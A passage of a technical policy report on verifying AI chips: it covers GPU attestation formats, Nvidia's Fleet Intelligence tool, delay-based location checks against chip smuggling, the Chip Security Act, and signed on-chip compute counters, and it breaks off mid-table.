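The current version of Nvidia's format, 3.0, has 31 detailed claims. Most of them record whether a check succeeded, such as whether the verifier could fetch a manifest. Only eight describe the GPU itself:

- its model, its unique identifier and the maker of its firmware
- its driver version and VBIOS version
- whether secure boot is on
- whether debug facilities are on
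- optionally, the physical connections between the GPU and NVSwitches, the chips that join GPUs in a server through NVLink

None of these claims describes how the GPU has been used. They do not even include uptime and boot count, which the IETF's general token format provides. An H100 that trained a model all month and an identical one that sat idle could return the same 31 values, apart from the nonce and the GPU's identifier.

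Nvidia's debug claim is also less detailed than the IETF's. Nvidia reports debug facilities only as enabled or disabled, with no equivalent of "disabled since boot". This may be tolerable for a firmware check, but it would be a weakness if the GPU ever ran a metering program.

### A common format for evidence from devices

Nvidia's claims are specific to Nvidia. An auditor who also had to check AI chips and network adapters from other makers would want them all to report in the same format. Poirier and colleagues propose a common format in their June 2026 profile, which covers device assignment, the step in which a confidential virtual machine accepts a GPU or other device as part of its trusted environment.

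On 28 August, Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the IETF's attestation working group whether it should take over the draft, with answers due by 11 September. The group adopted it, according to the IETF's record of the draft, and the first version under the group's name is dated 30 October 2026. The group is now responsible for the text, but it is still a draft and its details may change.

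The token in this profile contains a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes and a section for each device. For a device that supports SPDM, the section can hold certificates, measurements or both. There can be up to 239 measurement blocks, because SPDM reserves the remaining index numbers. Each block has a type and a value, and the value is either a hash or raw bytes. The profile lists eleven types, numbered 0 to 10:

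| Type | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Read-only start-up code; firmware that can change |
| 2, 3 | Hardware configuration; firmware configuration |
| 4, 10 | Measurement manifests, in free or structured form |
| 5 | Device mode |
| 6, 7 | Firmware version; firmware security version |
| 8 | A running hash that the device extends with each new measurement |
| 9 | Informational |

Every type with a defined subject concerns firmware, configuration or mode. A device can also report how its interface to the virtual machine is set up, including the memory ranges it uses, but only after the device has locked the interface against changes by untrusted software. Poirier and colleagues warn that a token describes the environment in so much detail that it may reveal something about the kind of computation in progress. But such hints don't measure the work, since an operator could keep the same configuration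 for a small job and a large one.

Two options in the profile would be risky for a regulator. First, the device's signature on its measurements is optional, and the lead attester can sign the combined token with its own key instead. In Poirier and colleagues' example, the lead attester is a program inside the virtual machine. If the operator controls that program and the GPU's signature is missing, the operator can write the GPU's measurements itself. Second, the profile accepts older devices that cannot attest at all, for which it requires only a vendor code and a device code. A regulator would have to demand the device's own signature and treat entries for older devices as unverified.

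### Joining the CPU's result to the GPU's

A GPU's report covers only the GPU, but the confidential virtual machine holds the data before the GPU receives it and can configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. A customer therefore needs to check both, and to confirm that the virtual machine is using that GPU.

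Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have proposed a format for the combined attestation result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026) covers confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In November 2026, the IETF still listed the draft as an individual proposal, last updated on 19 July.

The combined token has separate sections for the Intel processor, the virtual machine and each GPU. Each section has its own verdict, and the token also has an overall verdict. An optional claim records whether the verifier could prove that all the parts are bound to one another, which would rule out a report from a different server.

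Kostal and colleagues call their trust rule "all-or-nothing". A customer should release secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the rest. Their current preference is for the overall verdict to be the lowest of the individual ones:

$$s_{\text{total}} = \min(s_{\text{CPU}},\, s_{\text{VM}},\, s_{\text{GPU}_0}, \dots, s_{\text{GPU}_7})$$

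If even one of a server's eight GPUs fails attestation, the customer should send nothing. This rule makes sense for protecting secrets, since a single compromised GPU could leak the whole model.

In the draft's sample token, the overall verdict and the verdicts for the Intel and GPU sections are all "affirming", the favourable result. But the Intel section also gives the platform's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories. In the GPU section, the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for some of its firmware. The token is only an illustration (its GPU section mixes identifiers from a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip), but it shows how much a verdict depends on the verifier's rules. A regulator would need to choose those rules, or at least read them, rather than rely on the overall verdict alone.

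The GPU claims in this draft resemble Nvidia's own list and cover certificates, signatures, nonces, manifests and the comparison with reference values. The format copies only the manufacturer and model directly from the GPU's evidence. The draft adds a claim for the purpose of the report, because a GPU can also respond "out of band", through a management channel outside the virtual machine. An auditor might prefer that route because it avoids the software in the virtual machine, although the operator still controls the network.

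One claim on the Intel side records whether the virtual machine may use Perfmon, Intel's performance-monitoring feature. It is not a usage claim, because the token contains no Perfmon readings.

### Could a meter reading travel in these formats?

Neither draft mentions a meter for computation. Still, the formats leave room for one, and what follows is an inference from their structure.

A GPU with a trustworthy operation counter could report its reading as raw bytes in an SPDM measurement block. Judging by its name, the "informational" type seems the closest fit, and a structured manifest might suit several readings. A hash would not work, because the auditor would need to know the number already to check it. The usual 64-bit counter would overflow after about 13 hours if it counted single operations at 4 × 10^14 per second, which is 40% of a peak of 10^15. A 128-bit counter would avoid this,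 as would counting in units of a billion operations.

The verifier's software would also have to change. It compares measurements with fixed values in Nvidia's manifests, which can't list an operation count in advance. The software would have to leave the count's block out of that comparison and apply a different rule to it, for example that a reading must never be lower than the previous one. The measurement blocks also have no field for the time of each measurement. To show that a reading was recent, the GPU would have to use another block to report how much time passed between the reading and the signing.

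A metering program inside the virtual machine could also report its total today, without any change to the GPU. It could put the total in the combined token's field for data from software in the virtual machine, or in the 64 bytes that Intel's report reserves for custom data. But an auditor would then have to verify the metering program and find out whether the GPU figures it reads are reliable.

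So the message format is a small obstacle compared with protecting the counter itself.

### From a rented machine to a training cluster

Kostal and colleagues designed their profile for a customer who rents a virtual machine and distrusts the cloud company. A developer that trains a large model in its own data centre controls both the server and the software inside the virtual machine, so the encryption that keeps a cloud company out does not protect a regulator from the developer. The Intel section of the token includes hashes of the virtual machine's contents, so a regulator could require an approved image that contains a metering program. That would be far more intrusive than checking a GPU's firmware, because developers change their training software often.

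The regulator also has no secret to withhold if attestation fails. A cloud customer can keep its data safe by withholding the key, but a developer using its own data centre already has the data and the model. The developer can carry on training unless the law or a treaty provides a penalty.

The all-or-nothing rule also works poorly for adding up usage. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and each GPU has a 0.1% chance of failing a check on a given day because of a fault or an overdue update. About ten GPUs will fail, most likely in ten different servers. If the regulator applies the rule to each server, it rejects about 80 GPUs, 70 of which passed. If it applies the rule to the whole cluster, the chance that the cluster passes is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The regulator would do better to use the separate verdict for each GPU, accept the good reports and investigate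 the rest.

Kostal and colleagues also assume that a virtual machine keeps the same processors and GPUs throughout its life. The cloud company must block any attempt to add a GPU, because the attestation result describes the machine only when the verifier collected the evidence, but the sample token is valid for eight hours. In a large cluster, technicians replace faulty parts and software moves jobs between servers, so a list of components can quickly go out of date. A regulator could require a fresh attestation after every change, but frequent checks at random times would probably help more, because an operator who wanted to conceal a GPU would not announce the change.

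Kostal and colleagues' assumption that GPUs do not share a customer's confidential data with each other over NVLink fits training even less well. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several, which exchange intermediate results throughout training. A developer that wanted to keep its model confidential could not train this way under the profile.

Newer hardware no longer has this limit. On the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested, confidential computing did not support several GPUs together, so they assigned a single GPU to each virtual machine. Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic in confidential mode, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes. The draft does not reflect this change, and its NVLink assumption is worded identically in the May 2026 and July versions. Even a revised rule would cover only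 the GPUs in one virtual machine, while a large training run spans thousands of servers.

A regulator that only wants to count operations may not care whether NVLink traffic is secret, but it needs to know which GPUs worked on the same model, because legal thresholds apply to models rather than chips. Nvidia's optional claim about connections to NVSwitches gives part of the physical layout. The network adapters and switches that can now attest could fill in more of it, but their reports, like the GPU's, cover identity and firmware. Even a complete layout would not show which GPUs worked on the same model, because the same wiring can be used to train one model or many.

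### Who acts as the verifier

Nvidia runs its own verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which takes a GPU's evidence and returns a signed result. Other companies' verifiers often rely on it. Intel's Trust Authority, which attests Intel processors and optionally GPUs, normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. The GPU result in Kostal and colleagues' combined token also comes from Nvidia's verifier.

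A regulator that accepts such a result depends on Nvidia at every step. A cloud customer may be comfortable with this because it already trusts Nvidia's hardware with its data and Nvidia has little reason to deceive it. A regulator has more cause to worry because the operators it checks are among Nvidia's largest customers. Under a treaty, one state might also fear that Nvidia's home government could pressure the company.

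The regulator can run its own verifier. Nvidia provides software for checking GPU evidence locally, and Intel's Trust Authority can use a local verifier in place of Nvidia's service. The regulator would then check every signature itself and set its own rules, without needing Nvidia's service to be available for each verdict. But Intel notes that its local verifier still gets the manifests and revocation status from Nvidia.

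Manifests are signed files, so a regulator could store copies and keep checking the firmware versions it already knows, but it would need Nvidia's help again when an operator installed an update. Current revocation information is more urgent, because without it the regulator might accept reports from a chip whose key someone had stolen. The regulator could keep its own list of suspect chips, but Nvidia would probably hear of many problems first.

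Attestation depends on Nvidia's root key whichever verifier is used, though a register of inspected chips would make a falsely certified key harder to use. SPDM could also help, because it gives a device eight slots for certificate chains. BlueField-3 lets customers install their own chains in the extra slots. If Nvidia allowed this on its GPUs, an inspector could install the regulator's certificate and later recognise the chip without relying on Nvidia's root key.

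The regulator would also be trusting firmware it cannot read. A match with Nvidia's manifest shows that the GPU runs code Nvidia approved, but Gu and colleagues emphasise that most of the code behind confidential computing is closed. If future firmware counted operations, the regulator would want to examine that code, or have someone it trusts do so, before accepting the totals.

All of these verifiers rely on the GPU's private key being secret. Nvidia's threat model includes attackers who control the server, replace firmware or remove a GPU from its slot, but excludes those who open the chip's packaging to probe its circuits. Gu and colleagues describe such attacks as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring for a cloud customer, but a state that owned thousands of GPUs could sacrifice many of them to extract a single key.

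## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to run its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets a provider show US government auditors which Nvidia chips it has and where they are. It relies on the attestation that Nvidia built for confidential computing. Cloud customers use that attestation to decide whether to trust a provider with their data, whereas the auditors want to know whether the provider still has its chips or has let them go to China. The auditors face the same difficulty as a regulator of AI training, because the party they are checking controls the hardware.

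### From optional software to a requirement

Chinese companies need a US licence to buy the most advanced US-designed AI chips, and smugglers profit by supplying them without one. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports GPUs legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can be a handful of GPUs or as many as 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

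In December 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it was developing software to locate its chips. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company had already demonstrated the software in private and planned to offer it as an optional update. An Nvidia official said that it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. In public, Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an opt-in tool might do little against smuggling, since smugglers have no reason to install it.

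Nvidia made the tool generally available for free in May 2026. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, by November Nvidia had started requiring Southeast Asian cloud providers to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment was otherwise still voluntary.

The statement of 30 November went further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to some "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, outside the United States. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check whether the chips are still there. The timing suggests political pressure. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, Nvidia's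 chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees the next day, as lawmakers examined whether the company had done enough to keep its best chips out of China.

Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for providers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The company has also given no start date and has not explained how auditors will check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

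Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud service. The figure doesn't separate GPUs in the United States from those abroad, where smuggling is a concern, or newer GPUs that can attest through this tool from older ones that cannot.

### What the chip signs and what the operator's software sends

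Fleet Intelligence consists of a cloud service run by Nvidia and an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server. The agent collects the GPU's signed firmware measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks every day, and a customer can request one at any time.

The agent also collects a great deal of other information. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists about 100 items, which fall into four groups besides the attestation evidence:

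| Information | Examples | Does the chip sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation evidence | Firmware measurements, chip identity | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs |
| Inventory | GPU model, serial number, driver and VBIOS versions | The agent reads and sends it; Nvidia mentions no signature |
| Health | Temperatures, memory errors, faults on NVLink | As for inventory |
| Utilisation | Activity of the tensor cores, NVLink traffic, energy consumed | As for inventory |
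| Network address | The server's public and private IP addresses | As for inventory |

An auditor should assume that the operator's software is the only source for these other items, because the attestation report has no field for utilisation and Nvidia's documents describe no second signature, though they don't explicitly say that the items are unsigned. The signed evidence does include the GPU's identifier and its driver and VBIOS versions, so an auditor can check those parts of the inventory against it, but can't check the utilisation figures this way.

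These figures would be useful to a compute regulator if they were reliable. One of them is the share of clock cycles in which a GPU's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, are active. If a GPU with a peak of 10^15 operations per second reports 50% activity over 30 days, it has performed up to about 1.3 × 10^21 operations. An operator hiding a training run could alter the agent to report 5%, and the estimate would fall to 1.3 × 10^20. The GPU would still pass its daily attestation, because its firmware would still be the version Nvidia approved.

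The agent is open source, so customers can read the code to see what it collects, but anyone can also easily produce a modified copy. Nvidia says a recent test version adds validation of the values that the agent sends. This validation can catch malformed or impossible values, but it would not catch false values that are plausible.

An operator could sometimes understate a GPU's energy use without changing the code, because the agent reports the energy consumed since the driver last reloaded. A GPU that draws 700 watts for 30 days uses 504 kilowatt-hours. If the operator reloads the driver at the end of day 27, the agent will report about 50 kilowatt-hours on day 30. This would mislead only an auditor who looks at the final figure alone, since one with all the earlier readings would notice the drop and could add the two periods together.

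Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, can attest, but Nvidia supports attestation within Fleet Intelligence only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For an H100, the tool therefore provides monitoring but no cryptographic proof that the chip exists. An operator who had sold 100 H100s could in principle keep sending invented readings under the chips' serial numbers.

Location is the least clear part. The list of data has no entry for it, and the closest item is the server's public IP address, which anyone can use to look up an approximate location. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired IETF proposal, points out that operators can easily disguise this by routing traffic through another country. Customers also sort their servers into "compute zones", which stand for physical or cloud locations, and the test version of the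 agent has a setting for the zone. Because the operator types in this label, an auditor can't treat it as a measurement of where the chips are.

The delay-based measurement that the Nvidia official described in December 2025 would be much better evidence. However, Nvidia's published list of data doesn't mention it, and the company may make it separately from the agent's routine reports. An auditor would therefore have to ask Nvidia how a Fleet Intelligence location was determined before relying on it.

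### Locating a chip by signal delay

Delay-based verification checks a chip's location by timing its signed reply to a nonce from a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. Satellite navigation isn't suitable for this because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let $t$ be the measured delay, $s$ the shortest time in which the chip can produce a signature and $v$ the speed of the signal. The distance $d$ between the landmark and the chip satisfies

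$$d \le \frac{v\,(t - s)}{2}$$

The division by two accounts for the round trip. With $t$ = 10 milliseconds and a negligible signing time, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. If signing takes at least 4 milliseconds, the limit drops to 600 kilometres. A verifier that doesn't know $s$ can set it to zero and get a looser but still valid limit.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send GPUs to Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to the landmark in as little as 3 milliseconds, but 10 is more realistic because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out.

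A smuggler could try to beat this limit with a faster connection. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, and a chain of microwave towers would also avoid the detours. Even at 300 kilometres per millisecond, the reply from Shenzhen would take 17 milliseconds. A verifier that wants a limit no technology can break should use this higher speed and accept a larger search area.

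The chip must sign the reply because a smuggler could otherwise use a laptop in Kuala Lumpur to reply on behalf of GPUs in Shenzhen. If the landmark requires the GPU's signature, the laptop has to forward each nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which adds at least 25 milliseconds over fibre.

The delay gives only the chip's maximum distance from the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, in Jakarta or in the same building as the landmark. A second landmark can narrow the range. Jakarta is about 900 kilometres from Singapore but 2,300 from Bangkok, so a reply to a Bangkok landmark within 15 milliseconds would rule out Jakarta. The result is still an area, often a large one. Nvidia's method is about as accurate as looking up an IP address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. It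 is more secure, however, because an operator who can fake an IP address still cannot make a signal arrive early.

A slow reply is hard to interpret because a delay of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The landmark can send the challenge many times and keep the shortest delay, since congestion and detours only add time. If every reply is slow, the verifier needs a closer landmark or someone to check the chip's location in person.

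All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it on that laptop in Kuala Lumpur and answer every challenge on time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes recognising a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Export enforcement would need it to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them held by people trying to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

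### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that it can change, whereas the Chip Security Act would create a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a matching House bill. The House bill has support from both parties, including from Bill Foster and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

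On 28 June, Huizenga also offered a version of the text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, which often carries other legislation because Congress passes it nearly every year. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains the proposal but no record of a vote on it. Neither a committee's approval nor an offered amendment has the force of law.

The June version gives the Commerce Department this timetable:

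| Time after enactment | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for every covered chip that goes abroad |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening |

The bill as introduced allowed only 180 days, which critics called unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Huizenga's version relaxes the deadline and adds a provision that nothing in the bill directs the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The checks would have to rely on firmware and software, at least at first.

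The required "chip security mechanism" must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that the department names. Huizenga lists several acceptable mechanisms, including the delay-based check with a trusted landmark, a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site, and a non-cryptographic form of "attestation". In this form, a US-based company, or another that the department considers reliable, periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for. A cloud provider could therefore comply without its chips signing anything. The department can also accept other mechanisms and vary the requirement by region and company.

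The rule would apply to data-centre AI chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, but not to chips inside the United States. It may also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism, which they need because chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons.

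*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticized an earlier draft of the bill for not explaining how to verify location if someone had broken into the chip's trusted execution environment, or what would happen to customers who sent false telemetry. The June text partly addresses this. It treats violations as breaches of existing export law, with the same penalties, and requires the annual assessments to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. It still leaves the department to work out how to verify location after such a break-in.

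The bill does not require chips to report how much they have computed. Its closest provision requires the department, as part of its assessments, to examine methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. This could eventually lead to rules on usage, but only if the department decides that such mechanisms are appropriate.

### What it would cost

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of checking where exported chips are and studied how far location verification could improve enforcement. According to CSET's *Export Controls* page, they found that delay-based checks and physical inspections were the best methods. In the cost-benefit analysis that accompanies their report, delay-based checks were the more cost-effective of the two. CSET concludes that the most effective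 approach would probably be a delay-based system with a small number of inspections.

Delay-based checks are cheap, according to IAPS estimates reported by Transformer. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so the network might not need much new equipment. The cost hardly depends on the number of chips, because one landmark can challenge thousands of them, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site. At $12.5 million a year, checking a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip annually.

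The government's costs would also be modest. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that administering the committee's version would require $12 million in appropriated spending from 2026 to 2031. The estimate excludes what companies would spend to comply.

Even a few inspections can help a lot, because they can catch fraud that signal delays miss. Suppose an operator claims to have 1,000 GPUs in Malaysia but has sent 100 of them to China and uses their extracted keys to answer for them, so every reply arrives on time. An inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those GPUs. The chance that all 30 are there is about 0.9^30, or 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of discovering the fraud. One or two missing chips at a small site would be much harder to detect this way, though those losses also matter less.

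### Back doors, surveillance and sovereignty

The industry objects mainly on practical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, and the technology lobby group TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" requirements. They wanted a thorough review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and warned that the bill might cost too much and fail to achieve its goals.

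Nvidia's later actions weaken the claim that location checks are infeasible. By the end of 2025 it had built and demonstrated a version of them, and a year later it was requiring some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, also told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. The demand for testing is harder to dismiss, because a demonstration with cooperative users doesn't show how well the system would resist smugglers or how many legitimately used chips would fail the check in an ordinary week. The June version of the Act partly meets the industry's position, since it puts an assessment and public consultation before the final rule.

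Another objection is that location checks could serve as a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about this. Nvidia said its chips contain no back doors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It also argued that building either into a GPU would be a bad idea.

Delay-based verification needs neither. The landmark measures how long the chip takes to reply, but has no access to the customer's data or control over the chip. Nvidia also describes the Fleet Intelligence agent as read-only, and customers can confirm this in the published code. A foreign government still can't inspect most of the GPU's firmware, so it can't rule out a back door there. But this risk exists with any Nvidia GPU, whether or not it replies to a landmark.

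The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the related worry that mandatory location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on the design. A check that reuses the existing attestation function adds little new code, so it would add far less risk than a new feature that accepts outside commands. The June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or anything that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity. However, it does not ban such requirements, because it also leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged.

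That distinction matters to foreign buyers because some supporters of location verification have considered stronger measures. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) suggests that regulators might remotely lock or slow down noncompliant chips once chips have mechanisms for it. Location checks alone can't do this, but a regulator could use them to decide which chips to lock.

The bill's supporters respond to concerns about surveillance by saying that the data would stay with companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says that firms would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that agencies would get no real-time feed. Huizenga's June amendment makes this harder to promise, because it would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad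 and to require companies to supply the information. The department would not have to use this power, but foreign customers couldn't be sure that it wouldn't.

The sovereignty objection is more about appearances than technology. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location themselves, but says a government mandate would create the impression that Washington controls American AI products abroad. Customers who dislike this could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Huawei's chips were still well behind in quality and scale when Transformer discussed this risk in 2025, which limits how many customers would leave soon. Explaining how signal delays work is unlikely to reassure a government whose main concern is dependence on the United States.

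A narrower system might let owners prove that their chips are not in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended software for this purpose. O'Gara and colleagues likewise describe location verification as a way for owners to show that they have not diverted their chips, which could reduce the burden of complying with export rules. The owner would start the check, and the landmark would need to report only that the chip is outside China. Owners would have a reason to take part if doing so made licences easier to get, and the June amendment asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

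Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than that design requires. A location check doesn't need a customer's energy consumption or tensor-core activity. Nvidia has a reason to collect these figures, because operators want them for managing their own servers, but it could separate the export check from the rest. Use is also voluntary, and smugglers, unlike honest operators, won't opt in. The system therefore catches smugglers only if the authorities treat a refusal as grounds for an inspection or for denying the next licence.

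### Chips that stay in place but work for someone else

Even a perfect location check leaves a large gap in export controls, because a Chinese company can use GPUs without importing them. It can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and they will all respond to the landmark in Singapore on time. New Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia has said it will apply them worldwide.

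IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things an export authority may want to verify: where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Signal delay helps only with location. An auditor would need the cloud provider's customer records to verify who uses the chip, and some evidence of the work to verify what it is used for. Fleet Intelligence offers hints about the work, such as how busy the tensor cores are and how much data moves over NVLink, but they reach Nvidia through software on the provider's own machines. A provider that knowingly rented GPUs to a banned customer could change those figures before sending them.

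## Signed compute counters on the chip

The utilisation figures in Fleet Intelligence would be much harder to falsify if the chip counted its own work and signed the total. O'Gara and colleagues call this compute accounting. Compute accounting is still a proposal for AI chips, although most of its parts already exist in other devices.

### From the meter to the verifier

The verifier records the chip's public key before any counting starts. A meter then counts clock cycles, arithmetic operations or something else that rises with the chip's work. When the verifier requests a reading, the security module signs the meter's total $c$ and the time of the reading $\tau$, along with the usual nonce $n$ and firmware hash $h$:

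$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; n \,\|\, h \,\|\, c \,\|\, \tau)$$

Ideally, a TEE would collect the readings, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a module that does little more than sign them might be enough. This would leave less code for an attacker to exploit and avoid the delays that a TEE's encryption can cause. A separate processor outside the AI chip could also collect the readings without slowing the chip, although it is unclear how much access to the chip it would need.

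### Choosing what to count

Floating-point operations are the obvious thing to count because the legal thresholds use them. But chips can also multiply matrices with integer arithmetic, so a counter attached only to the floating-point circuits would miss some AI work. Counters could also measure memory transfers, traffic between chips, or energy use.

O'Gara and colleagues also report an argument for using clock cycles, which are fairly easy to count and harder to tamper with. However, cycle counts give an imprecise estimate of the computation performed. For example, a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform about 670,000 FLOP per cycle. In 30 days it runs 3.9 × 10^15 cycles, enough for 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation it performs only 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP, so the estimate is 2.5 times the actual figure.

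A chip could count several quantities at once, which would make tampering easier to notice. If its memory traffic is consistent with a month of training but its operation count is close to zero, the verifier has good reason to investigate.

### Protecting the total

A trustworthy count needs four parts besides the signing module, and each prevents a different false report:

| Part | What it does | False report it prevents |
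|---|---|---|
| Secure meter | Counts work and ignores the user's attempts to reset it | The operator resets the count on day 27 and reports three days' work as a month's |
| Monotonic counter | Keeps a total that can only rise, even when the chip is off | The operator switches the chip off to return the total to zero |
| Protected memory | Stores the total and the signing key out of the operator's reach | The operator overwrites the total, or copies the key and signs invented readings |
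| Real-time clock | Dates each reading | The operator presents an old reading as a new one |

The monotonic counter must keep its count when the power goes off. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the running count has to be in fast memory, which loses its contents without power. Flash memory keeps its contents, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest copying the count to flash periodically, perhaps once an hour. A capacitor would hold enough charge to save the latest value if the power failed between copies.

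The capacitor matters because the operator can cut the power at any time. Without it, an operator could restart the chip every 59 minutes, just before each copy, and hide almost a whole month's work. Another defence is to add a fixed amount to the total each time the chip starts. If that amount is an hour's work at peak speed, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations, each restart adds more to the total than it hides. An honest operator who restarts the chip twice a month would overstate its total by at most 0.7%.

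(Blowing a tiny fuse for each step would make a count almost impossible to reverse, but a chip has far too few fuses to count operations this way. The method suits rare events, such as the use of a new licence.)

An operator might also speed up the clock by changing the chip's temperature or interfering with its power supply. If the clock ran three days ahead, a three-day-old reading would carry today's date and look new. Sensors could detect such interference and erase the signing key, after which the chip could no longer report. The clock also needs a battery to keep time while the chip is off.

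### Adding up a month of readings

Consider an operator with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and pass 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The verifier collects a signed reading $c_i$ from each chip at the beginning and end of a 30-day period and computes

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \bigl(c_i(30) - c_i(0)\bigr)$$

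The subtraction removes any work from before the period. If all goes well, each chip contributes about 1.037 × 10^21 and the total is 1.037 × 10^25. In practice some chips will cause trouble. The readings below are in units of 10^18 FLOP:

| Chip | First reading | Last reading | What happened | What the verifier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,200 | 6,237 | Nothing unusual | 1,037 |
| B | 4,800 | 104 | The count fell | Up to 2,592 |
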